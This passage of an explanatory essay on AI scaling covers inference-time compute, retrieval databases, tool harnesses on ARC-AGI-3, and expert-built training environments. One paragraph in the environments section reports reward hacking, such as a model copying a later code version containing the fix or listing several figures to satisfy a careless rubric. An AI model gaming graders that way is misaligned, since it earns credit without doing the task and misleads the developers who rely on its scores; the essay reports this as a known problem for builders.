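|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg had earlier suggested that about half the gain came from each source. But they measured the effect of training by switching off the model's reasoning mode, and even then the model wrote about twice as much as the older one. Ord's method corrects for this extra output.

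Readers of Ord's work objected that the base model, the other post-training and the test settings may all have changed between the two public models. A better base model would strengthen Ord's conclusion, because his method would wrongly credit reinforcement learning with the base model's improvement. Other differences could strengthen or weaken his conclusion, and one pair of models can't establish a general rule.

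The split also depends on which change we make first, as it did for chain-of-thought prompting and model size. Ord credits 28 points on MATH to longer answers, but he did not test the older model with answers up to 30 times as long. If that model could not have used the extra length, all 34 points required training. Ord recognises this dependence, and his figures are a better guide to who pays for the gain, since the cost of the larger part recurs with every answer.

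That cost may not be permanent, because a company can train its next model on the current one's long solutions, which moves some of the benefit back into training. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, mentions reports that OpenAI trained o3 partly on data from many runs of o1. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of tests fell by a median factor of 73 a year, which makes such data cheaper to produce. It isn't clear from public data how far companies rely on this method.

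Another objection, from Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, is that people also need more time for larger tasks, so using more compute on them isn't necessarily inference scaling. Suppose an AI system does a one-hour, $100 job for $1 and later does an eight-hour, $800 job for $8. The cost has risen eightfold, but it is still 1% of what a person would cost. Redwood Research would call it inference scaling only if that percentage went up. It suspects that most progress in 2025 left the percentage about the same, but its charts use invented data to illustrate the idea. The objection doesn't affect Ord's three tests, where the questions stayed the same, but it weakens any argument that rising bills for AI agents show progress is unsustainable.

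### Agents that work for twelve hours

In July 2026 ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, claimed to have found a scaling law for agents that improve while they work. *EdgeBench* (2026) describes 134 tasks in fields such as software, science and formal mathematics. An agent works on each task for at least 12 hours, and can test its work and submit it to a hidden grader for feedback. The model's parameters don't change. The agent improves by using its notes, files and the results of earlier attempts, so this is a long form of revision with outside feedback.

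ByteDance ran five models for about 38,000 hours in all. Averaged over the tasks, each model's best score so far followed an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of time t:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

Khatri and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to reinforcement learning compute. In this curve, S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time needed to reach half of it, and β is the steepness. In EdgeBench, curves fitted to the first 6.5 of 12 hours predicted the rest with a typical error of less than one point out of 100.

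The fit is very close, with an R² of at least 0.997 for every model, partly because a best-so-far score can never fall and averaging over 134 tasks smooths out the jumps in individual runs. Three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, with typical errors of 0.40 points, compared with 0.39 for this formula. A straight line in the logarithm of time had an error of 0.72, so the evidence that the curve bends is stronger than the evidence for this particular formula. The forecast covered less than a doubling of time, and equal time doesn't mean equal compute, because models run at different speeds.

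Another experiment tested whether the agents learned from experience or just had more chances to succeed. On 17 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 in one continuous 12-hour run, while the best of six separate two-hour runs averaged 36.1. The feedback was useful even though most individual attempts failed. In one run, in which an agent had to reproduce an analysis of gravitational waves, only 27 of 224 submissions noticeably improved the best score.

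ByteDance also reports that learning speed, measured as the points gained in the first two hours, doubles about every three months across successive model releases. Chen (2026), in *China's ByteDance discovers new scaling law that could sustain AI boom*, reported that agents can double their learning speed by interacting with their environments for long periods. But progress slows within a run. Opus 4.8 gained 6.7 points between the second and fourth hours and only 0.4 between the tenth and twelfth.

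### A new curve and the original hypothesis

Ord quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who sees the move to reasoning models as a continuation in which "the underlying thing that is being scaled changes a bit". This is close to the any-input reading, and the evidence partly supports it. Attempts, tokens and hours are measurable, and researchers have used short runs to predict longer ones. On the fixed-recipe reading, the new curves are not evidence for or against the original claim, which was about pretraining compute.

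The smooth shape of a curve is also weak evidence that scale produces intelligence. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) traces Brown and colleagues' power law to the mixture of problems in a test. On any one problem, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. The average over a whole test falls more slowly because a few very hard problems remain. If success rates p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average share left unsolved is

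∫ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1)

or 9% after 10 attempts and 1% after 100. This calculation assumes nothing about how the model works. A program that guessed at random would follow the same curve if the problems had the same spread of success rates and a checker recognised the right guesses.

How much a model gains from inference compute depends heavily on its training. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, the Pythia models solved none of the competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts, perhaps because they had seen little code. In EdgeBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 31.0 after 12 hours, while Opus 4.8 reached 39.0 after two. The clearest example is in *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), where longer reasoning made an untrained audio model much worse. Longer reasoning brought no clear benefit after ordinary reinforcement learning,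 but it helped after training that also rewarded the quality of the reasoning.

The inference curves are therefore best treated as a separate regularity. They would support the original hypothesis more directly if models learned to use longer answers well from larger pretraining runs alone. Snell and colleagues expected that future models would not need special fine-tuning for revision and checking, because of both greater scale and more training data aimed at those skills. Developers have since increased both, so we can't tell from the public record whether scale alone would have been enough.

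## Retrieval, tools and the software around the model

A language model can also draw on things outside its parameters while it answers, such as a searchable store of text, a calculator, or a program that keeps its notes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar games with one version of the surrounding software and 99.9% with another. The model was the same both times, so neither size nor training can explain the difference. Results like this weaken the link between a model's size and what it can do, unless the ability to use outside help comes from scale.

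### How RETRO looks things up

Extra parameters give a model more computation per token and more room to memorise its training text. In *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) tried to separate these two benefits with RETRO, a model that could search a database of text as it wrote.

RETRO splits a text of 2,048 tokens into 32 chunks of 64 tokens. Its database holds chunks from other documents, each stored with the 64 tokens that followed it. BERT, a small language model whose weights stay fixed, turns every chunk into a list of numbers. When RETRO finishes a chunk, it finds the database chunks with the closest lists. Its attention layers then use those chunks and their continuations to help predict the next chunk. RETRO predicts the first chunk without retrieved text because there is no earlier chunk to search with. During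 training, the researchers excluded passages from the same document, which could have revealed the text to be predicted.

In tests, RETRO's database held 1.75 trillion tokens. With about 7 billion parameters, RETRO roughly matched GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, models 25 times its size, on the Pile. *Evolution of Natural Language Processing Technology* (2023) reports that RETRO beat Jurassic-1 on 10 of 16 datasets from the Pile and the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on 9. Retrieval helped about as much as a tenfold increase in parameters. This benefit stayed roughly constant as the model grew from 150 million to 7 billion parameters, and increased with the size of the database.

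Much of that benefit may have come from copying. Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, rebuilt a 425-million-parameter RETRO and compared its loss with retrieval on and off. Retrieval cut the loss by 11% overall, by 42% on computer code and by only 3% on Wikipedia. Almost all of the reduction came from tokens that also appeared in the retrieved passages. Retrieval raised the loss very slightly on the other tokens. Borgeaud and colleagues had argued that RETRO did more than copy because it still gained on chunks that shared at most eight consecutive tokens with the database, but Norlund and colleagues found that even shorter overlaps could greatly lower the loss.

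Their database was only about 2.5% as large as RETRO's, so the balance could differ at full size. Copying is also useful when a user asks where somebody was born. But given this result, the fact that RETRO matched GPT-3 on the Pile is weak evidence that a small model with a database can do everything else GPT-3 could.

### The size of the store as an input

Shao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, treated the amount of searchable text as another quantity to scale, alongside parameters and training tokens. They built an open store of 1.4 trillion tokens, called MassiveDS, and used ordinary language models without RETRO's special layers. The system simply put the three best-matching passages into the prompt. These are the scores of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, in per cent:

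| Test | No retrieval | Wikipedia only | MassiveDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 64.1 | 72.6 | 77.0 |
| Natural Questions (search queries) | 26.6 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 45.8 | 48.3 | 49.3 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 36.6 | 38.5 | 39.4 |

Scores on the two factual tests rose steadily as the store grew. With fewer than 100 billion tokens to search, the model beat the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on both. The gains on the exam questions were much smaller, and even with retrieval the smaller model did not outscore the larger one.

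Building the store takes relatively little compute. A retriever with 177 million parameters reads each token once, which takes about 5 × 10^20 FLOP for 1.4 trillion tokens. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on the same text would take about 120 times as much. Using the store offsets some of this saving, because the model has to process the retrieved passages with every question.

Token count is only a rough measure of a store's value. Wikipedia alone, at a few billion tokens, did as well on Natural Questions as all of MassiveDS, because the benchmark's reference answers come from Wikipedia. A larger store helps when it adds the right page and the retriever finds it. When Shao and colleagues reordered the search results using the known answers, scores rose well above those of any real retriever they tried.

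More recent work separates the model from an external store during pretraining. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* that ordinary models mix facts and language patterns across billions of parameters, which makes a single fact hard to check or update.

### How many facts fit in the parameters

Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, calculate a limit on memorised facts. They treat a fact as a name, an attribute and a value, such as Thierry de Sienne, birthplace, Germany. A model with P parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(bP) possible settings. If it is to be able to learn any table of facts, it needs at least one setting for every possible table. With n names, and V_a possible values for attribute a, that requires

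P ≥ (n / b) × Σ log2(V_a)

where the sum runs over the attributes. The number of parameters must therefore grow in proportion to the number of facts.

In experiments by Houliston and colleagues, each invented person had one of 7 birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations. Recording all four facts takes 31.2 bits, an average of 7.8 bits per fact. They cite earlier evidence that language models store about 2 bits per parameter, which implies about four parameters per fact, so a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 1.8 billion such facts if it stored nothing else. The small models they trained from scratch needed about eight parameters for each additional fact.

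The limit is a worst case, since it assumes the facts are unrelated. When the researchers made members of a family more likely to share a birthplace, address and occupation, the models needed fewer parameters because they could learn the pattern.

A model that looks up facts avoids the limit. Houliston and colleagues prove that a Transformer with at most eight blocks can answer questions about any number of people if it can query a database. The model only has to recognise which attribute the question is about, copy the name into a query and copy the result into its answer. Its size depends on the number of attributes, not the number of people, though the database still needs space to store the information.

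Small models did not always learn to do this. When the training set had fewer than about 1,000 facts, they memorised the answers even though they had a database, and they failed when the researchers replaced it. With more facts, they learned the general form of a query, and the number of parameters they needed stopped growing.

The team also fine-tuned existing models of up to 8 billion parameters. Memorising tens of thousands of facts lowered their scores on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, especially in the smaller models. Learning to query the database took fewer than 20 training steps and left those scores almost unchanged. The facts were invented, though, and stored in a tidy database with a fixed query format, which is much easier to search than the web.

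### What happens in a tool call

A model can only produce text, so using a tool requires a program that reads the text and acts on it. *Toolformer* (2023), an early demonstration, had GPT-J, a model about one twenty-fifth the size of GPT-3, insert possible tool calls into ordinary text. *Toolformer* then ran the calls, kept those whose results made the following words easier to predict, and fine-tuned GPT-J on the text with those calls included. When the fine-tuned model writes a call, the program pauses generation, runs the tool, inserts the result and lets the model continue.

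A tool helps more with tasks the model does poorly on its own. A calculator helps greatly with arithmetic, as *What Are Tools Anyway?* (2024) explains, but passing a translation to another, usually smaller, language model helps little because language models already translate well. This fits the compute multipliers Davidson and colleagues estimated for Toolformer, which were large for facts and arithmetic but not for translation.

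Current agents repeat this exchange many times. The harness, which is the program around the model, assembles the prompt, carries out the model's tool calls, adds the results to the conversation and calls the model again until the task is finished. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the definition "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness". The harness also determines which parts of the model's earlier work remain available to it, which mattered a great deal for Astra.

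### Multiplying two eight-digit numbers

Take 48,215,937 × 73,604,128, which is 3,548,891,998,587,936. A model could produce this answer in three ways.

A model asked to multiply two eight-digit numbers could answer directly from its weights. It can't have memorised the product, because there are about 8 × 10^15 pairs of eight-digit numbers, and at 2 bits per parameter a table of the answers would take roughly 2 × 10^17 parameters. The weights would have to contain a method of multiplication. That is possible in principle, since products follow a rule and Houliston and colleagues' limit applies only to unrelated facts. But a Transformer has a fixed number of layers to work out each token, and a digit in the middle of the answer depends on eight products and on everything carried over from the columns to its right.

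The model could also write out long multiplication. Its first line would be 48,215,937 × 8 = 385,727,496, followed by seven more lines and a sum. Each step is easy, but there are 64 one-digit products and 16 columns to add. If the model gets each of these 80 steps right 99% of the time and never checks its work, the whole answer is right 45% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it is right 92% of the time. The weights need only a method for small steps, because the page holds the intermediate results. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves something similar for chains of facts, such as the birthplace of a person's mother. Answering directly requires many more parameters as the chain gets longer, but a model that writes down each link needs only as many as it would for a single fact.

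A model with a calculator forms a system that can multiply, but the model only has to recognise that the problem calls for multiplication, copy 16 digits into the call and copy 16 digits back out. A much smaller model could do this equally well, and the large model would lose the ability if someone removed the calculator. In *Towards Practical Tool Usage for Continually Learning LLMs* (2024), models made every call correctly on one set of language tasks, and all the errors came from the tools.

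People who ask whether "the model" can multiply eight-digit numbers may mean any of these, so reports of test results need to include what the model had available.

### One model and two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI system can learn unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. Scores depend on how few actions the system needs compared with people, who can solve all the games. ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses on a held-back set of games.

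The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface. It supplies all the information needed to solve each game, and the model must decide what to write in its visible notes and carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's private reasoning from one request to the next and, when the conversation gets long, uses "compaction" to shorten it so that the model can reuse earlier work. These are some of the results, with the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars:

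| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* emphasises that Astra scored 34 points higher in OpenAI's harness, the Provider Adapter, with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. On the games it solved in both harnesses, Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter, presumably because it didn't have to work out the game again at each move.

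ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure because the Standard harness is the same for every developer. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The 99.9% figure measures how well Astra does with the memory features built for it. Many reports compared 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the Standard harness, and TNW acknowledges that its launch coverage did so. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

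OpenAI had defended its own settings in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argues that it trains and sells its models with these features, so a test without them measures a product that nobody uses. That is a good reason for a customer to prefer the higher score, but a weaker one for a researcher comparing developers, since each developer would then use a different harness.

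The two models' results also show that the harness was not enough by itself. Similar features took Sol only to 38.3%, although on a different set of games. The Provider Adapter gave Astra no information about the games and no program that could solve them. It mostly returned the model's own earlier reasoning, so the extra 37 points came from abilities that Astra already had but could not fully use when it kept losing that reasoning.

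Other harnesses supply more, such as PRO-LONG, which let Astra write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict the patrols. ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together, and says that the people it tested had no such help. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands harness, against 30.16% on the official leaderboard. The higher score is a vendor's figure for its own product, and the two scores may come from different sets of games.

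Adding software around a model does not always raise its score. In a contest that ARC Prize (2026) ran on the same benchmark, one prize-winning entry, which used the open model GPT-OSS-120B, got its top score with all of its extra software turned off.

### Does using outside help require scale?

One view is that retrieval and tools break the link between parameters and capability. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) says that RETRO substantially weakened the link between a model's size and its knowledge. For facts, the evidence is strong. Houliston and colleagues' models had at most 600,000 parameters, yet learned to look up facts in databases they had not been trained on.

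The opposing view is that using outside help is a skill models acquire through scale. Shao and colleagues' experiments give it some support. On simple factual questions, where the model only has to find the answer in the passage, Pythia models gained as much from retrieval as better-trained OLMo models. On MMLU and MedQA, which require more reasoning, retrieval improved OLMo's results, but Pythia stayed near chance with or without it, even at 12 billion parameters. Parameter count can't explain the difference, because the OLMo models had only 1 and 7 billion. They had trained on more and better text, up to 3 trillion tokens against Pythia's 300 billion, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of scale and data quality on their ability to use a passage.

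A model's existing knowledge can interfere with retrieval. *The Library Theorem* (2026) tested models that had to find answers by reading an index, then a section, then a page. The models followed this procedure when the pages held random codes or numbers, but when the pages held familiar encyclopedia facts, most runs in one test never opened a page, and the models made up plausible answers from memory. A model with more knowledge in its weights may need more training on when not to rely on it.

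Both views are partly right, because they concern different parts of the work. Storing facts and doing arithmetic no longer require a large model, but deciding what to look up and reasoning about the results still depend heavily on training. OpenAI's successive models scored 0.4%, 7.8% and 62.7% on the official ARC-AGI-3 harness, so they got much better at keeping useful notes and acting on them with much the same help from the harness. The scores don't show whether the improvement came from larger training runs or different ones.

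The fixed-recipe reading does not cover any of this, because its formula has no term for a database or a harness. The any-input reading can count the tokens in a database, though a Wikipedia token improved results on Natural Questions far more than an average token did. It fits retained reasoning less well, because a developer switches that on once and can't keep increasing it. The Astra result fits the elicitation reading well, though here software brought out the ability without any change to the model.

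Tools are hard to fit into the general-method reading. People wrote all of a calculator's rules, and no amount of training compute will make a network better at multiplication than a calculator that is always right. Sutton's argument is about knowledge that researchers build into the learning system itself, so he could reply that a general learner can use a calculator, as people do. Astra's maze programs fit his argument better because the model worked out the rules of the game and wrote the tool itself.

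## Paid experts and hand-built training environments

A model can use a calculator instead of learning multiplication, but no existing tool does a lawyer's or an accountant's job. Models have to learn such work from examples and practice, and the web offers little of either because it mostly shows finished documents, not how people produced them. AI companies therefore pay specialists to create training material. OpenAI used about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. In the second quarter of 2026 one supplier, Mercor, organised 2.5 million hours of expert work, according to its chief executive, Brendan Foody, in Sequoia Capital's talk *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*. At 500 working hours a quarter, that equals about 5,000 full-time jobs. To critics, this looks like the old practice of building human knowledge into programs by hand, which scaling enthusiasts expected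 to die out.

### What the experts produce

The simplest product is a worked solution. An expert receives a task, such as valuing a company in a spreadsheet, and writes out every step. Developers then train the model to predict those steps, as OpenAI did with GPT-3 in the first stage of InstructGPT. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for this purpose (Forethought, *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion*, 2026).

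A rubric is a list of criteria for grading work that has no single right answer. For example, a rubric for a memo about a lease might give 3 points for finding the clause that lets the tenant leave early, 2 for the correct notice date and 1 for advising the tenant to write to the landlord. A memo that omits only the advice earns 5 points out of 6, and reinforcement learning uses that score, 0.83, as the reward. A second language model often grades the work. Rubrics are hard to write because the author has to foresee what a model might do. Foody says a slide deck can have ten good approaches and dozens of possible mistakes.

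An RL environment is a simulated task in which a model can practise by trial and error. It has a starting state, allowed actions and a grader. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the trade for Epoch AI's newsletter, and their examples include copies of Airbnb, Excel and the Bloomberg terminal. One copy of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks, such as building a table of revenue by region, while a coding environment often supports only one.

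### A legal environment from start to finish

Mercor has published an environment for corporate law. Lawyers from large firms such as Latham & Watkins write a scenario based on a project they worked on. They also outline the data room, which holds the documents the legal team would have to read, by listing its emails, messages and files, along with the file sizes. Language models help to write the documents, and software loads them into a copy of Google Workspace to create the starting state.

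In one task, the model has to compare the maximum liability of an oil tanker firm and an energy firm under a petroleum law, taking account of everything in the data room. Mercor's environments let a model act through tool calls, typed commands or clicks on a simulated screen. Each attempt can start from an identical copy of the files, so a mistake in one attempt doesn't affect the next.

The grader is a rubric that the lawyers write. A model in training might make 100 attempts at the task, and the rubric should rank them as a group of lawyers would. To test this, Mercor collects ten attempts from the model, scores them, and has software and people check whether the scores match the quality of the work.

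Barber and Denain's interviewees worried most about reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the task. In a coding environment, the model may find a later version of the program that already contains the fix. In a legal task with a careless rubric, it could get credit for a memo that lists several liability figures, one of which is right. Other faults come from the builders. Some copied websites are too buggy to be useful, some tasks are impossible, and some contractors secretly use language models to write what they sell as their own expertise.

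A sound task can still be useless if it is too easy or too hard, because the model learns nothing from GRPO when every attempt gets the same score. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%, and one suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. At a success rate of 2.5%, a group of 64 attempts contains at least one success 80% of the time, but a group of 16 does so only a third of the time. Foody looks for tasks that a model fails on its first attempt but solves once or twice in 16. That preference fits the elicitation reading, since training works best on tasks that the model can already do occasionally.

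The table gives typical prices from Foody, from Barber and Denain, and from Kourabi and Patel's *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026). The compute figure is a forecast from Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (2025).

| Item | Approximate price |
|---|---|
| Simple copy of a website | $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a product such as Slack | $300,000 |
| One task, usual range | $200–$2,000 |
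| One task, full range at Mercor | $50–$10,000 |
| Ten hours of an expert's time at $150 an hour | $1,500 |
| Compute spent on one task over its lifetime | $2,400 |

Erdil and colleagues assume that a model makes 64 attempts at a task and writes 500,000 tokens per attempt. At $15 per million tokens, the task costs $480 to use in one training run and $2,400 in five. They argue that a laboratory spending this much would be foolish to save money on the task itself. In August 2025 they predicted that laboratories would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task. Their company, Mechanize, builds such tasks, so it would benefit from that spending. Most of the prices Barber and Denain heard were lower, although Foody mentions customers who pay $2,000 for a legal task.

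### Billions for data, tens of billions for compute

Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to a financial document that The Information obtained. 茄子 (2026) relays the figures in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* ("The AI 'data factory' behind OpenAI and Anthropic"). About 91% of the revenue came from developers of foundation models, and Mercor passed roughly two-thirds of it on to contractors. By July its revenue was running at $2 billion a year and it was paying contractors over $4 million a day, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. In November investors valued the company at $20 billion. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, puts Mercor's network at more than five million experts.

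The figures for its older rivals are less certain. Sacra's *Surge AI* estimates Surge's annual revenue rate at $1.2 billion in 2024, and *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) gives $1.4 billion for 2025. But Kourabi and Patel thought in January 2026 that the annual rate was closer to $1 billion. They also put Scale AI's 2024 revenue above $1.4 billion. That is hard to reconcile with *Scale's new CEO on life after the $14.5 billion Meta deal* (Heath, 2026), which calls 2025 Scale's best year ever and gives an annual rate of $1 billion. If the lower figures for Surge and Scale are right, the three companies together take in about $4 billion a year.

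Laboratories spend much more on compute than on data from outside suppliers. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* puts the outside spending on data at billions of dollars a year and the spending on compute at tens of billions. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the year from September 2025, while Barber and Denain cite a projection of $19 billion for OpenAI's research compute in 2026. These comparisons leave out the cost of the laboratories' own staff, who also build environments, and of the compute used to generate data.

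In February 2026 Chetan Rane, who manages Scale AI's products for agents and environments, said that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. Kantrowitz (2026) reported this under the headline *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, which is a broader claim than Rane made. Rane was describing the projects of one supplier, which had lost business from several laboratories after Meta bought 49% of it, not how the industry divides its compute.

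### The charge of hand-engineering

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel criticized this way of training in two June 2026 essays. The first, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, argues that AI has improved mainly through more and better data, much of it specific to single tasks. Some job listings are for specialists who can turn old files into polished Word documents, and others are for lawyers who can write realistic merger reviews. Patel estimates that each skill requires at least hundreds of experts. Reinforcement learning doesn't remove the need for them, because practice only helps a model that already has some chance of finding a right answer.

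Patel contrasts this with how people learn. By his estimate, a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens before adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. He also uses the Chinchilla law to show that larger models can't close the gap. When α and β are equal and the developer divides compute in the best way, the penalty for finite size equals the penalty for finite data. An infinitely large model would have no size penalty, so its data penalty could double without raising the loss. Since that penalty is B/D^β, the model could then manage with fewer tokens by a factor of

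2^(1/β)

which is about 7 for β = 0.35. Patel gets about 10 with the constants from the original paper. Either figure is tiny beside a gap of up to a million. The calculation stretches the law far beyond the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained, but it is a serious problem for anyone who expects the fixed recipe to become as efficient as human learning.

Patel also cites as evidence the quick progress of open models, which trail the best closed models by about four months. He reasons that competitors can copy data through a public interface but not training tricks. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a model's answers also reflect whatever the tricks contributed, and a competitor who trains on those answers gets some of that benefit too.

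In the second essay, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel asks why models were slow to learn to operate ordinary software, even though a program can easily check whether an agent has booked a room. He argues that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that thousands of copies of a model can practise it in parallel from the same starting point. Amazon won't let a thousand agents practise on its checkout page, so somebody has to build a copy of the site. That works for shopping, but nobody can build a copy of running a company, winning a lawsuit or getting a candidate elected. These tasks take months or years, and nobody can replay them to find out which decision mattered.

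Sutton had made a more general objection in a September 2025 interview with Patel. He agreed that language models use a great deal of computation, but said they are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them eventually, which would make language models another example of his bitter lesson rather than a vindication of it.

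### Rules and exercises

Millidge compared this kind of data to expert systems, for which engineers interviewed specialists and turned their knowledge into rules. A rule for the tanker question might be: if the ship carried crude oil and the spill was in coastal waters, multiply its tonnage by a fixed rate to get the limit on liability. The program applied the rules in sequence, and its behaviour changed only when an engineer edited them. The material that experts now write is used in training instead.

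| | Expert system | Model trained in an environment |
|---|---|---|
| How to solve a problem | People write it as rules | The model learns it from its attempts |
| What counts as a good answer | Mostly implicit in the rules | People write it as a rubric |
| Example problems | People use them to test the rules | People build them for practice |
| Understanding of ordinary language | People write it for a narrow range of inputs | The model learns it in pretraining |
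| A case that nobody foresaw | The program often has no rule for it | The model may cope, but unreliably |

On this comparison, the charge applies best to worked solutions, which contain the expert's method. Even then, the model can apply what it learns from them to cases that differ in wording and detail, whereas a rule covers only the conditions its author named. A rubric specifies what to reward, and the model has to discover how to achieve it. But a detailed rubric can reveal much of the method. One that gives a point for checking the exclusions and another for converting the currency is close to a list of instructions.

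Writing a rubric is similar work to building an expert system, although the finished products are less alike. Both require people to anticipate mistakes and exceptions in one narrow field, then start again in the next. Whether this stops this training method from scaling depends on how much of the work machines can take over and how far a model's skills transfer beyond the tasks people build.

### Automating the builders

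Much of the work of building coding tasks can be automated. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a public collection that starts from 450,000 changes that programmers proposed to open-source projects. Software selects the changes that fixed a well-described problem and came with tests. A language model then works out how to install each program, and the pipeline runs the tests before and after the programmer's fix. It keeps a task only if at least one test fails before the fix, every failing test passes after it, and nothing that worked before has broken. That leaves 21,336 tasks, about one for every 21 proposed changes. Another pipeline, SWE-smith, creates additional tasks by having a model insert bugs into working code.

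Such tasks can be very cheap. *The Training Grounds* (2026) cites an average of about $4 per environment for AutoEnv, which has coding agents write the environments. But SWE-rebench also depends on a large amount of human work, because programmers had already written the projects, fixes and tests for their own reasons. Law firms have plenty of old documents, but these don't come with programs that check them.

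Foody says that models can help with nearly every part of building a legal environment except deciding what counts as a mistake. A model that writes a rubric for its own weaknesses may get half the criteria wrong, which makes the rubric too unreliable for training. He allows exceptions, such as cyber security, where an attacking agent can test a defending one, and weaker models, which can learn from tasks that a stronger model writes. Alex Ratner, Snorkel AI's chief executive, told Reuters in *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand* that he expects all useful training data to need some human input and some automation. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments, told Transformer that the supply of top experts limits production and that rushing production results in "slop".

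All three sell data or environments that depend on human expertise, so they have a reason to stress how necessary people are. Kourabi and Patel are more optimistic about rubrics written by models, but they report that laboratories still mostly use ones written by people. Patel expects agents to build good copies of software once they can program well enough. That would speed up practice on office software but would not help with elections or lawsuits.

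### Transfer to work outside the environments

If training on some tasks improves a model at many others, a laboratory doesn't need an environment for every job. Foody gives an example from Mercor, which trained GLM 4.7, an open model, on 1,800 tasks from the collection that includes the legal one, using about $500,000 of compute. The model's score in corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6%. He says it also improved on GDPval, OpenAI's test of work from 44 occupations, and on an older Mercor test without data rooms, but he did not say by how much. The evidence for transfer is therefore a supplier's claim without figures, since the corporate law score is for work close to the training tasks.

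The compute cost about $280 per task. If each task took ten hours of an expert's time at $150 an hour, the experts cost over five times as much as the compute. So although laboratories spend far more on compute overall, human labour can be the larger expense for a company that adapts an existing model.

Academic experiments on simpler problems have found mixed evidence that skills transfer between fields. Cheng and colleagues' model improved at an unrelated planning task after practice in mathematics alone, but Zhang and colleagues' small models could not apply arithmetic to a kind of story that was almost absent from their pretraining data. Skills evidently can transfer to a new field, but this may depend on whether pretraining covered it.

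People who sell or study training data are cautious about how well this training generalises. Rane told Kantrowitz that there was proof of some generalisation but also "fundamental limitations". One environment builder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but carry over less well to other abilities. Patel calls this an open empirical question and cites Dario Amodei's remark that a model trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones. He asks how office exercises would prepare a model to build a business if practice on short tasks doesn't prepare it for longer ones of the same kind, but admits that he may be reading too much into the remark.

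### Does every occupation need its own data?

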